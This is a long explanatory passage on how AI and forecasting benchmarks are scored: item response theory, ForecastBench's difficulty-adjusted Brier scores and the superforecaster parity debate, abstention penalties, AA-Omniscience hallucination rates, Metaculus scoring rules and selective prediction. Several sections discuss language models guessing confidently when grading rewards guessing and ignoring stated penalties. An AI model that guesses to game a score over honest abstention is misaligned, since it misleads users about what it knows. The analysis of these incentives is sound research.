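The Epoch Capabilities Index applies item response theory to entire benchmarks. Developers typically report their models' scores on a selection of benchmarks, which changes as old tests become too easy, so a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 may have no benchmark in common. The index's response matrix has a row for each model, a column for each benchmark, and a percentage score in each filled cell. The fit produces a single capability value for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, where the slope serves as the discrimination parameter.

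Once the benchmarks are on the scale, a model's score on any of them indicates its capability. Suppose benchmark P has a difficulty of 0 and benchmark Q has a difficulty of 2, both with a slope of 1. A model that scores 73% on P has a capability of 1, and a model that scores 50% on Q has a capability of 2, so the second model is stronger despite its lower score. The scores of models that took both benchmarks show that Q is two units harder than P.

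Scores near 100% give poor estimates of a model's capability. On the formula's scale, the step from 98% to 99% is as large as the step from 50% to 67%, so a few wrong entries in a benchmark's answer key could noticeably change the estimate. Benchmarks near a model's own level are much more informative, so it is important that models from neighbouring years share several of them.

Giving each model a single capability value in the index also means assuming that a model's advantage doesn't depend on the benchmark. A model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at programming will get a higher value if its developer reports mostly mathematics scores. If developers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their models do best, the unreported scores are missing not at random, and the fit can't show this.

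Researchers also use the index as a reference for other tests. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a forecasting test on simulated worlds, reports how closely its ranking of models follows the index. It also shows how much the mix of questions can matter. In one set of 300 questions, three question types made up 27% of the questions but accounted for 58% of the models' total error. A forecaster who skipped those types would look far better than an equally skilled one who answered everything.

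### Why ForecastBench stopped using raw Brier scores

Forecasting tests need new questions for each generation of models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the ideal test as one that asks about future events and scores the forecasts as the events resolve. The correct answers cannot leak before the events happen, but once an outcome is known, the question is no longer a fair test for newer systems.

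The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks, and forecasters answer with probabilities. Half are "market questions" from platforms like Metaculus and Polymarket, where a crowd has already put a probability on the event, such as a human setting foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are "dataset questions", which software generates from sources such as stock prices, economic statistics and Wikipedia. One asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later.

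The benchmark originally ranked forecasters by their plain Brier scores. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that this worked while everyone answered the same questions, but stopped working when forecasters began to answer different ones.

The best achievable Brier score depends on the question. If an event has a true probability p, a forecaster who knows p will score p(1 − p) on average. For an event with a 50% chance, that is 0.25. A careless forecaster who says 10% for an event with a 5% chance will average only 0.05. Someone who forecasts coin flips perfectly would therefore look five times worse than the careless forecaster.

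### How ForecastBench estimates difficulty

The replacement is a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which uses the benchmark, gives the formula:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

Difficulty is on the same scale as the Brier score, so forecasters generally do badly on questions with a high difficulty. Suppose the average difficulty is 0.08. A forecaster who scores 0.15 on a question with a difficulty of 0.20 gets an adjusted score of 0.03. Another who scores 0.04 on a question with a difficulty of 0.01 gets 0.11, which is worse. If all forecasters answered the same questions, the adjustment would change everyone's average by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

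For market questions, the difficulty is the market's Brier score, which is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the price implied a 30% chance and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.49. Like system Z in the example, the market makes it possible to compare any two forecasters, because it has a forecast for every market question since the benchmark began. Before the final constant is added, the adjusted score is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's, so a negative value means the forecaster did better than the market.

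Dataset questions have no market, so the institute estimates their difficulty with the two-way model, using the scores of the AI systems that answered them. Those systems then form the chain between two forecasters. According to *ForecastBench Stability Analysis*, the Forecasting Research Institute's code documentation, the estimate excludes models more than 365 days old. Older models probably forecast worse as their knowledge goes out of date, which would make new questions look harder than they are. The limit also lengthens the chain. A model that was new in July 2024 leaves the estimate by July 2025, so linking forecasts from July 2024 to forecasts from spring 2026 takes at least two intermediate models.

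ForecastBench's two leaderboards treat market questions differently. The method above applies to the tournament leaderboard, where systems may use search engines and other tools. On the baseline leaderboard, which tests models without tools, the two-way model estimates the difficulty of market questions too. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's public data, reports the institute's explanation that a system with tools should be measured against the current market price, but a model without them is at a disadvantage.

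Each forecaster's overall score is the plain average of its dataset score and its market score. Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown the result as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

A higher index is better. A forecaster who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 and an index of 50%, and a perfect forecaster has an index of 100%. The change of scale doesn't affect the ranking on any given day.

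### Forecasts that never arrived

ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment accounts for rounds of questions that came out before a system existed. If a system took part in a round but left some questions unanswered, ForecastBench fills in each missing forecast with 0.5. A system must have answered at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard.

Filling a blank with 0.5 gives it a Brier score of 0.25, whatever the outcome. An honest forecaster who believes that an event has probability p expects to score p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25, and so has no reason to skip the question. This holds however difficult the question is, because the adjustment subtracts the same amount whether the question is answered or left blank. Only an overconfident system could gain by skipping questions, if it would score worse than 0.25 on them.

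The penalty is moderate. A system that averages 0.10 on the questions it answers and leaves 5% blank scores 0.1075. Without the 95% rule, a system with the same average that answered only a tenth of the questions would score 0.235. Most of that score would come from filled values, so the system's rank would mostly reflect how few questions it had answered.

Filling in 0.5 for a missing forecast is a pessimistic assumption about what the system would have predicted, since even copying the market price would usually score better. The weather benchmark *TCBench* fills gaps with a similarly poor forecast. A pessimistic fill penalises a system as heavily for a server crash as for choosing to skip the question.

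### Evidence that the adjustment works

The institute tested its method on simulated forecasters whose true ranking it knew. According to Dominus, who summarises the institute's technical report, ranking forecasters by difficulty-adjusted scores gave a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores. Metaculus's Peer Score, which compares forecasters with others on the same question, reached 0.81, and a score based on skill relative to a reference forecast reached 0.78.

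Some of the simulated samples had a larger gap than usual between how hard the questions were for the market and how hard they were for the forecasters. This makes the test more demanding, because the market's errors in those samples are a poorer guide to what the forecasters found hard. But a simulation can only include problems its designers thought of, and it can't establish that the assumption holds for real forecasters.

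The rankings also take time to settle, so the institute waits 50 days before adding a system to the main leaderboard. According to the institute's own analysis, as Dominus describes it, by then the correlation between the market rankings and later ones levels off at about 0.8 to 0.9, and about 70% of the systems in the top quarter stay there.

### The claim of parity with superforecasters

Thirty-nine superforecasters, people whom researchers identified as unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, answered ForecastBench questions once, on 21 July 2024. Every later comparison between them and an AI system uses those answers. By August 2026, 57 of the market questions and 521 of the dataset questions they answered had resolved, while some AI systems had answered more than 3,000 market questions over 33 rounds.

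The gap in time was already a concern in October 2025, when the superforecasters led with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and the best AI system, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Bastani and colleagues acknowledged that the two had no questions in common, so the comparison was "fully extrapolated through intermediate models". A few months later, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds repeated the point for the newest systems in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. They projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

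Parity came somewhat earlier than the central estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published on 16 July 2026, reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. In tests of the hypothesis that a system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, the p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from the startup Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also scored higher than the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before.

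A p-value of 0.41 gives little reason to reject equality, but it doesn't show that the two are equal, because a small sample can produce a high p-value even when there is a real difference. Here the sample of human forecasts is small, particularly for market questions, which count for half of the overall score.

The institute cautioned that its comparison relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, that results may shift as more questions resolve, and that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially. It concluded that the results were more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

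### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by professional superforecasters, objected eight days later. It has a commercial interest in the outcome, but readers can check its arguments against the data and the institute's own publications.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* mainly objects that the institute compared continuously improving machines with a fixed human baseline. The method exists to compare forecasts from different dates, so an old baseline is not a flaw in itself. For market questions, the comparison is valid if the superforecasters would have had the same edge over the market in 2026 as in 2024. If prediction markets have become more accurate since 2024, an AI system that matches the old human edge against today's prices has done something harder than the superforecasters did, or something easier if markets have become less accurate.

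Good Judgment also argues that the 2024 exercise did not show superforecasters at their best. They worked largely alone, under time pressure, and rarely updated their forecasts, although earlier research had found that teams do better than individuals. The company's earlier article, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, says that about eight people forecast each question, compared with at least 16 in even its most basic commercial projects. No difficulty adjustment can correct for this, because the benchmark estimates how AI compares with the median of individual superforecasters under the conditions of July 2024. A customer deciding between an AI system and a team of professionals needs a different comparison.

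In the same article, Good Judgment points out that the sources of the dataset questions are now public, so developers can prepare for them in a way the superforecasters couldn't. This threatens the extrapolation more directly, because new systems could gain an advantage on these questions that they would not have had on the original, unfamiliar ones.

The last objection, from Good Judgment, is that the parity announcement did not discuss whether the leading systems were forecasting independently or adjusting market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before the deadline, and Bastani and colleagues had found in 2025 that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. When a forecast from Cassi's system differs a lot from the market price, a language model reviews the difference and may adjust the forecast.

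But copying market prices can't by itself explain Cassi's score. Dominus calculated that a system that submitted the price it saw would have had a market index of 70.93 in August 2026. Copying the price on the deadline itself, which was more accurate, would have given 72.26. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters scored 75.6. The superforecasters had also seen the market prices, and some of their written explanations refer to them.

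### The August 2026 reanalysis

Dominus used 423,396 resolved market forecasts to examine what the published index measures. One finding was that the superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, even though none of their forecasts had changed. In April, Good Judgment had cited their lead over the nearest AI system, which had 75.8.

The cause is the average difficulty that the formula adds back. On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters had a raw Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, so their edge was −0.0173. That edge stayed fixed while new, harder questions resolved and raised the pool's average difficulty. The April difficulty below is calculated from the published index.

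| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' edge over the market | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Average difficulty of all market questions | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Adjusted Brier score | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Published Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

Every forecaster's index moves with the same average, so the order on any one day is unaffected. But figures from different dates are not comparable, and readers may not notice because the index looks like an absolute measure of accuracy. Epoch AI, which republishes the benchmark's results, describes it as a scale on which 50% is an uninformed guess and 100% is perfect. Comparing the superforecasters' 80.3 from April with Cassi's 76.6 from August gives the superforecasters a lead of almost four points, but the August figures put Cassi ahead by one point. Dominus recommends publishing the edge, which stays constant.

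Subtracting the market's Brier score is fair only if a forecaster's edge over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus found that when the market's Brier score rose by one unit, the average forecaster's rose by only about two-thirds of a unit. The adjustment subtracts the full unit, so it gives the average forecaster too much credit on questions that the market got badly wrong.

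Some of this pattern comes from luck. Suppose the price implies a 10% chance and a forecaster says 20%. If the event happens, the market scores 0.81 and the forecaster 0.64, so the question counts as very hard and the forecaster appears to have done well on it, even though 10% may have been the right probability. Dominus ran a second check that didn't depend on the outcome, grouping questions by how far the market price was from 50%. The average forecaster's edge was again best where the market was least certain. It differed by 0.035 between the most and least certain groups, which is twice the superforecasters' edge over the market.

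A forecaster who happened to draw many uncertain questions could therefore get a better adjusted score without being more skilful. The superforecasters drew a different mix of questions from the AI systems, but this had very little effect on their score. Most of the 527 forecasters in the analysis were worse than the market. Among the 90 who were at least roughly level with it, the pattern was much weaker, and the extreme groups differed by 0.013. Correcting the superforecasters' score with this smaller pattern moved their edge only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The correction was small because their questions over-represented the middle of the range and under-represented the near-certain end, and these effects nearly cancelled out.

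The uncertainty from the small sample is much larger than that correction. The 95% interval for the superforecasters' edge runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016, and the interval for Cassi's system, whose edge is −0.0220, runs from −0.0403 to −0.0055. The two intervals mostly overlap. The reanalysis supports the institute's conclusion that the two are about level on market questions, and gives little evidence that Cassi's one-point lead on the index is meaningful. It doesn't test the chain of AI systems behind the dataset scores.

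### Comparisons on the same questions

An evaluator could avoid the extrapolation by giving new systems the old questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) did this with the July 2024 set and found its system statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Difficulty needs no adjustment in this comparison because both answered the same questions. However, most of the events had already happened, so the result depends on keeping the outcomes out of the model's training data and search results. ForecastBench prevents such leaks by never asking systems about resolved questions, but this leaves old and new systems with few or no questions in common.

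The cleaner solution is for both sides to forecast new questions at the same time. The institute announced in July that it would run a new superforecaster round in autumn 2026, but no results appear to have come out by 5 December. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), published on 19 November after conversations with people at the institute, still cited the July finding. Good Judgment doubts that repeating the 2024 design would settle much, and would prefer a continuing competition in which forecasters can update their answers.

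Metaculus runs a direct contest between its professional forecasters and AI bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot. The people, questions and AI systems differ from those on ForecastBench, but this comparison needs no difficulty adjustment and also shows the best AI forecasters roughly level with expert humans.

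## Scoring rules that count an abstention

If a system chose to leave a question blank, an evaluator can score "I don't know" as one of its possible answers. The methods so far treat it as missing information. Scoring it means the evaluator doesn't have to guess what the system would have answered. The result estimates what a user receives, and the points for each outcome reflect how much that user dislikes a wrong answer.

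### The price of a wrong answer

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer costs p points. A system with a probability c of being right expects to score c − p(1 − c) if it answers. That beats the 0 points for a blank when

c > p / (1 + p)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a system should answer when it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 3, it should be more than 75% sure. Scoring a correct answer 1 and an abstention 0 is a convention, because adding the same amount to all three scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the best decision or the ranking of systems that faced the same items.

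In the worked example, System A has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so it scores 70 − 30p. System B has 54 right, 16 wrong and 30 blanks, so it scores 54 − 16p.

| Penalty p | Answer only if more than this sure | A | B | A, if it had skipped all the hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 54 | 54 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 60 | 48.7 | 52 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 38 | 48 |
| 3 | 75% | −20 | 6 | 36 |
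| 9 | 90% | −200 | −90 | 0 |

B leads only if p is above 8/7 (about 1.14), which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 53%. A user who thinks a wrong answer does exactly as much harm as a right answer does good should narrowly prefer A. A user who thinks the harm is 20% greater should prefer B.

B leads at high penalties because it left 30 items blank, not because it knows more. On the 70 items both systems answered, A has more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so it is ahead by 4 + 4p points at any penalty. On the other 30 items, A gets 12 right and 18 wrong, which lowers its score once p is above 2/3, while B gets 0 for its blanks. At a penalty of 3, A could have scored 36 by skipping every hard item, compared with B's 6. B would also have gained by skipping its ten hard items, but only to 24. If nobody told A about the penalty, its score of −20 partly reflects a habit of answering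 every item.

### School exams and Chow's rule

Exam boards began penalising wrong answers because students who know nothing still get some multiple-choice questions right by luck. Formula scoring corrects for this:

formula score = right answers − wrong answers / (k − 1)

Here k is the number of options per question. With five options, the penalty is 1/4 and the threshold is 20%, which is the success rate of a blind guess. A blind guesser gains 1 point a fifth of the time and loses a quarter of a point the rest of the time, for an average of zero. The SAT, a US college admission test, used this rule until 2016.

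Formula scoring removes the average gain from random guessing, but it gives students no reason to admit doubt. A student who can rule out one of five options should guess among the rest, with a 25% chance of being right. The most likely of k options always has at least a 1/k chance of being right, so leaving a question blank never raises a student's expected score. Students who dislike gambling may leave it blank anyway and lose points on average.

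The American Mathematics Competitions set a higher threshold, 25%. A right answer earns 6 points, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting 1.5 from each and dividing by 4.5 gives 1, 0 and −1/3, so partial credit for a blank is equivalent to a penalty for a wrong answer. A blind guess among the five options scores lower on average than a blank.

C. K. Chow worked out the general rule for machines in a 1970 paper on pattern recognition. A machine that reads characters, for example, can reject an unclear one and pass it to a person. Chow assigned a loss of 0 to a correct reading, 1 to an error and d to a rejection, and showed that the machine should reject whenever its most likely reading has a probability below 1 − d. In the notation used here, d is 1/(1 + p), so Chow's threshold is again p/(1 + p). The rule also gives the lowest error rate for any given share of rejections, provided the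 machine's probabilities are correct. Varying d traces a trade-off between errors and rejections, an early form of the risk-coverage curves that researchers now draw for language models.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most AI benchmarks set the penalty for a wrong answer at zero. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, 2025) uses this fact in its explanation of hallucination.

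Their argument starts with a grader that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with any chance of being right then has an expected score above zero, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Abstaining is therefore never a model's best move, whatever probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. If two models have the same knowledge, but one abstains when uncertain and the other always guesses, the guesser will rank higher.

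They then checked ten influential benchmarks. Nine give no credit for an abstention, including GPQA, the software-repair test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. The tenth, WildBench, grades answers on a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score below a helpful-looking answer with invented facts. Language models grade several of the ten and sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as right, which further increases the advantage of guessing.

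Kalai's group concludes that developers who tune their models for these benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. Adding another hallucination test would change little while nearly all the other benchmarks reward guessing. Giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, because the benchmarks still reward guessing whenever the search finds nothing useful.

The mathematics is sound, but the incentive explains models' behaviour only to the extent that developers train towards benchmark scores, which the paper does not test. Other parts of training may also encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about grading and adds that the reward models used in training can score confident, fluent text higher than accurate text.

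### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai's group proposes keeping existing benchmarks and adding a sentence to each question's instructions. The sentence would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer scores 1 and "I don't know" scores 0. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% (the paper mistakenly prints 2) and 9 at 90%. A threshold of zero is ordinary grading, and the instruction would then be to make a best guess.

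This scoring rule is modelled on exams such as India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine, where candidates know in advance that wrong answers are penalised. Most earlier research on hallucination that used a penalty left it out of the instructions.

Stating the penalty matters because no model can score best at every unstated penalty unless it is always right. As with A and B here, a model that answers more questions wins when the penalty for errors is low, and one that abstains more wins when it is high. A model given the penalty can adapt. In the last column of the table, A answers everything until the threshold passes 40%, its success rate on the hard items, and then skips those items. It beats B at penalties both below and above that point. The threshold can then be somewhat arbitrary without making the test unfair.

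An evaluator could also ask the same questions at several thresholds and compare the right and wrong answers at each. As the threshold rose, a model with what the paper calls behavioural calibration would answer fewer questions and keep answering those it was most likely to get right. The model would not have to state a probability, which can sound unnatural in conversation.

Kalai's group acknowledges that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. These categories equate a slightly wrong date with a dangerous medical error, and leave no room for a hedged answer or a clarifying question. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in *Why OpenAI's Solution to AI Hallucinations Would Kill ChatGPT Tomorrow* (2025) that users would abandon a chatbot that declined even 30% of their questions. This commercial objection applies to a high threshold in a consumer product, but a benchmark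 that states several thresholds would still reward a model that guesses freely when the penalty for errors is small.

### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

The proposal works only if models act on the penalty they read, and the evidence from 2025 was discouraging. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a test of 11 leading models on school mathematics problems, medical exam questions and GPQA. Every prompt allowed the model to reply "I don't know". The control prompt mentioned no points, while other prompts specified 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer.

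In one version, the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points, so a model should have answered only when it was more than 99% sure. A model that answered all 100 questions and got 80 right would score 80 − 2,000 = −1,920, compared with 0 for declining them all. The models still almost never abstained, and the researchers call them "penalty-blind".

The test was harder than the one Kalai's group proposes because the prompt gave the points but not the 99% threshold, which the model had to work out itself. The prompt also ended with the instruction "You should provide an answer that maximizes the expected reward", which a model might interpret as a request for an answer.

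Other experiments show that models can abstain when they are unsure. In the tests by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o's abstentions followed its own confidence. The models Moon tested abstained far more often when the prompt included one line about the format of the reply that didn't mention a penalty. Models seem to react strongly to how a prompt describes abstaining and much less to the stated penalty for a mistake. If so, a benchmark with stated penalties would partly measure how well a model converts points into a confidence threshold for answering, a skill separate from both knowledge and awareness of its own uncertainty.

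*Honesty over Accuracy* tries to solve this in training instead of in the prompt. Models received a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and a fixed penalty for an error. On logic puzzles, models trained with higher penalties answered more cautiously, and each did best at the penalty used in its training. However, the developer sets the penalty once for all users, whereas Kalai's group wanted a single model that would adjust to any penalty in the prompt.

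### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis runs the best-known test that penalises wrong answers, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The original version had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it with version 1.1 in October, after removing questions that had become too easy or that it had already published. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

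For each model the firm publishes whole-set accuracy, the hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct) and a net score:

net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

The net score is a penalty score with p = 1, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. In the worked example, A leads B by 40 to 38, although B looks far better on hallucination rate, at 35% against 100% for A.

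The table shows results from autumn 2026. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and the two Gemini models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and those for Claude Fable 5.2 come from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate and ranks its accuracy second to Fable 5.2's, so Astra's accuracy is between about 65% and 79%. Asterisks mark values calculated from the firm's rounded figures.

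| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Net score (p = 1) | Score at p = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 57%* | 12%* | 67 | about −30* |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 65–79%* | 59% | 12–21%* | 44–67* | −120 to −30* |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65%* | 50% | 17%* | 48 | about −90* |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5%* | 54 | about 20* |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2%* | 46 | about 30* |

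Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, 12 per 100 questions against 17. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, which is 21 per 100 for Fable 5.2 and 35 per 100 for Opus 5.5. This denominator shrinks as a model answers more questions correctly.

A model's hallucination rate can therefore rise even when it makes no more errors. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and leaves 30 blank. Its hallucination rate is 10/(10 + 30), or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the blanks, it has 80 right, 10 wrong and 10 blank, and its rate doubles to 10/(10 + 10), or 50%.

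Readers often mistake the hallucination rate for the share of answers that are wrong. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, defined it as incorrect answers divided by total answers and reported an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Under that definition, the two figures would add up to 142% of the answers. With the correct denominator, the model got about 40% of all questions wrong. Similarly, Fable 5.2's rate is 57%, but of its answers that were clearly right or wrong, about 13% were wrong.

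The rate is useful for measuring how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer. Its weakness as a ranking is that a model that answered nothing would score a perfect 0%. On the Artificial Analysis page, a tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. In an earlier snapshot of the page, another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest, at 1%.

The ranking of the large models depends on the penalty. Fable 5.2 leads clearly at p = 1. At p = 3 it is roughly level with both Gemini models, and at p = 9 Argon has the highest score. But Artificial Analysis didn't run the models with a penalty of 9, so the last column only shows how their existing answers would score. A model that adjusted to the higher penalty might score much higher.

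Combining the hallucination rate with accuracy can lower a model's score when it learns an answer. In the firm's overall Intelligence Index, accuracy has a weight of 10% and the share of non-hallucinations (1 − hallucination rate) has a weight of 5%. Suppose Fable 5.2 gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, with 9 blank or partly right. Accuracy then contributes 7.90 points and non-hallucination 2.14, for a total of 10.04. If the model learned the answer to one of the nine, accuracy would contribute 8.00, but the hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, so non-hallucination would contribute only 2.00 and the total would fall to 10.00. The loss is tiny, but a score that subtracts a fixed penalty for each wrong answer cannot fall when a model learns an answer.

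Results from different versions of the test are not comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 15% for Argon on the old questions in September, but its rate on the new questions a month later was 4%. GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed, from 51% to 50%. On the old questions, Argon had an accuracy of 50% and Astra 63%, but the penalty for errors left them with net scores of 42 and 43, because Astra gave more than twice as many wrong answers.

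The September results give some support to the argument that benchmarks shape behaviour. Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its Intelligence Index in January 2026. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut its hallucination rate from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, without losing accuracy. Kalai's group would predict such a drop once a prominent index starts to count wrong answers, though OpenAI may have had other reasons to make the change. Options to decline are also spreading to older tests. For example, the Decision Index from Artificial Analysis now includes the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an added choice to decline.

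### Forecasters who choose their questions

Forecasting platforms let people leave most questions blank, and few people answer all of them when hundreds are open. Near-certain events allow the lowest Brier scores, so a forecaster can get a low average by avoiding uncertain ones.

Merkle, Steyvers, Mellers and Tetlock (2017) found in *A Neglected Dimension of Good Forecasting Judgment* that good forecasters tend to answer more questions than poor ones, and that taking the choice of questions into account can improve estimates of skill. In Rubin's terms, the skipped answers are missing not at random.

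Metaculus removes much of the reward for choosing easy questions by scoring forecasters against one another. Its *Scores FAQ* defines the log score as the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster's peer score on a question is the average difference between their log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100.

Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 80%, 60% and 50%, and it happens. Their log scores are −0.22, −0.51 and −0.69, and their peer scores are +37.9, −5.3 and −32.6. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero. On an easy question where everybody says 99%, everybody gets a peer score of zero, so nobody gains by answering it.

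An average of peer scores would still reward people for answering only the questions where they expect to beat the others. Metaculus tournaments therefore add up the scores and count a skipped question as 0. This is the same score as an average performance, so forecasters gain by answering any question where they expect to do better than average. Prizes are proportional to the square of the total, so a forecaster with twice another's total gets four times the prize. Those with a negative total get nothing.

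The platform's baseline score instead compares each forecast with a know-nothing forecast, which is 50% on a yes-or-no question. Anyone who forecasts honestly expects to score at least zero, so they have no reason to skip a question. For example, somebody who believes an event has an 80% chance gets +68 if it happens and −132 if it doesn't, or +28 on average. *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores* explains that the leaderboard for this score adds up the results across questions, so it favours people who answer many of them.

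Metaculus also averages each forecaster's score over the whole life of a question, with zeros for the time before their first forecast. A forecast stands until the forecaster changes it. In the platform's example, a person skips the first day of a five-day question, then forecasts 40% on the second day, 70% on the third and fourth, and 80% on the fifth. The event happens, so the daily baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, and the average is +27. A person who waits until the last day, when the answer may be nearly obvious, earns only a fifth of that day's score.

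Without such a rule, forecasters could raise their scores through timing alone. A question such as whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve early only if the answer is yes. If the score covered only the time until the question resolved, a forecaster could predict nearly 100% at first and lower the figure later. An early yes would earn an excellent score. If the answer turned out to be no, the early mistake would be averaged over the full period. Metaculus prevents this by counting the score as zero from the resolution date to the planned closing date.

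Before March 2024, Metaculus rewarded coverage directly. Its tournaments used each forecaster's total score relative to the median forecast, in this formula:

take = e^score × coverage

Coverage here was the average share of each question's life during which the person had a forecast standing, and prizes were proportional to the take. Someone who answered half the questions from the day they opened had 50% coverage, which halved their take. But someone who copied the crowd's median on every question would have a relative score of about zero, full coverage and a take of about 1, and would win a prize without doing any forecasting of their own.

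Metaculus closed this loophole by hiding the crowd's median for a time after each question opens. This period can count for half or even all of a question's coverage, and a forecaster who waits for the median loses that share. The newer peer scores have the same weakness. The crowd's median usually beats most of the individuals who contribute to it, so a copier's total would be positive.

Peer scores depend on who else answers. The same forecast earns a lower peer score on a question that attracts only experts than on one that attracts beginners, so a forecaster can gain by choosing questions that weaker forecasters answer. Subtracting a question's average score has the same fault. This dependence on other forecasters may partly explain why the peer score recovered the true ranking less well than ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment in the Forecasting Research Institute's simulation.

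## Comparing accuracy at equal coverage

A penalty score requires the evaluator to decide how bad a wrong answer is. The evaluator can avoid that decision by comparing the systems' error rates when each answers the same share of the items. If one system answered everything, the evaluator drops its least confident answers until its coverage matches the other system's.

In the worked example, A answered all 100 items and B answered 70. Suppose A reports a confidence with each answer, and 20 of its 30 least confident answers are wrong. Without those 30, A has 60 right answers out of 70, or 86%, against B's 54 of 70, or 77%. A's selective accuracy was seven points lower than B's when A answered everything, but it is almost nine points higher at 70% coverage.

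That result depends on how well A's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If its confidence were unrelated to correctness, the 30 withheld answers would include only about nine wrong ones, and A would lose to B with 49 of 70 right. A needs at least 15 wrong answers among the 30 to beat B. It would probably have enough even if its confidence reflected only whether an item was easy or hard, since 30 of its answers to hard items would include about 18 wrong ones.

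### How to draw a risk-coverage curve

Withholding the least confident answers is called selective prediction. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, use a pair of functions like that of Choe and colleagues, but their second function, g(X), gives the probability of releasing an answer instead of withholding it. Two quantities describe the pair:

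coverage = E[g(X)]

risk = E[loss × g(X)] / E[g(X)]

If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer 0, the risk is the error rate on the answered items, which is 1 minus selective accuracy. A developer might set a maximum risk of 2% and look for the pair with the highest coverage within that limit.

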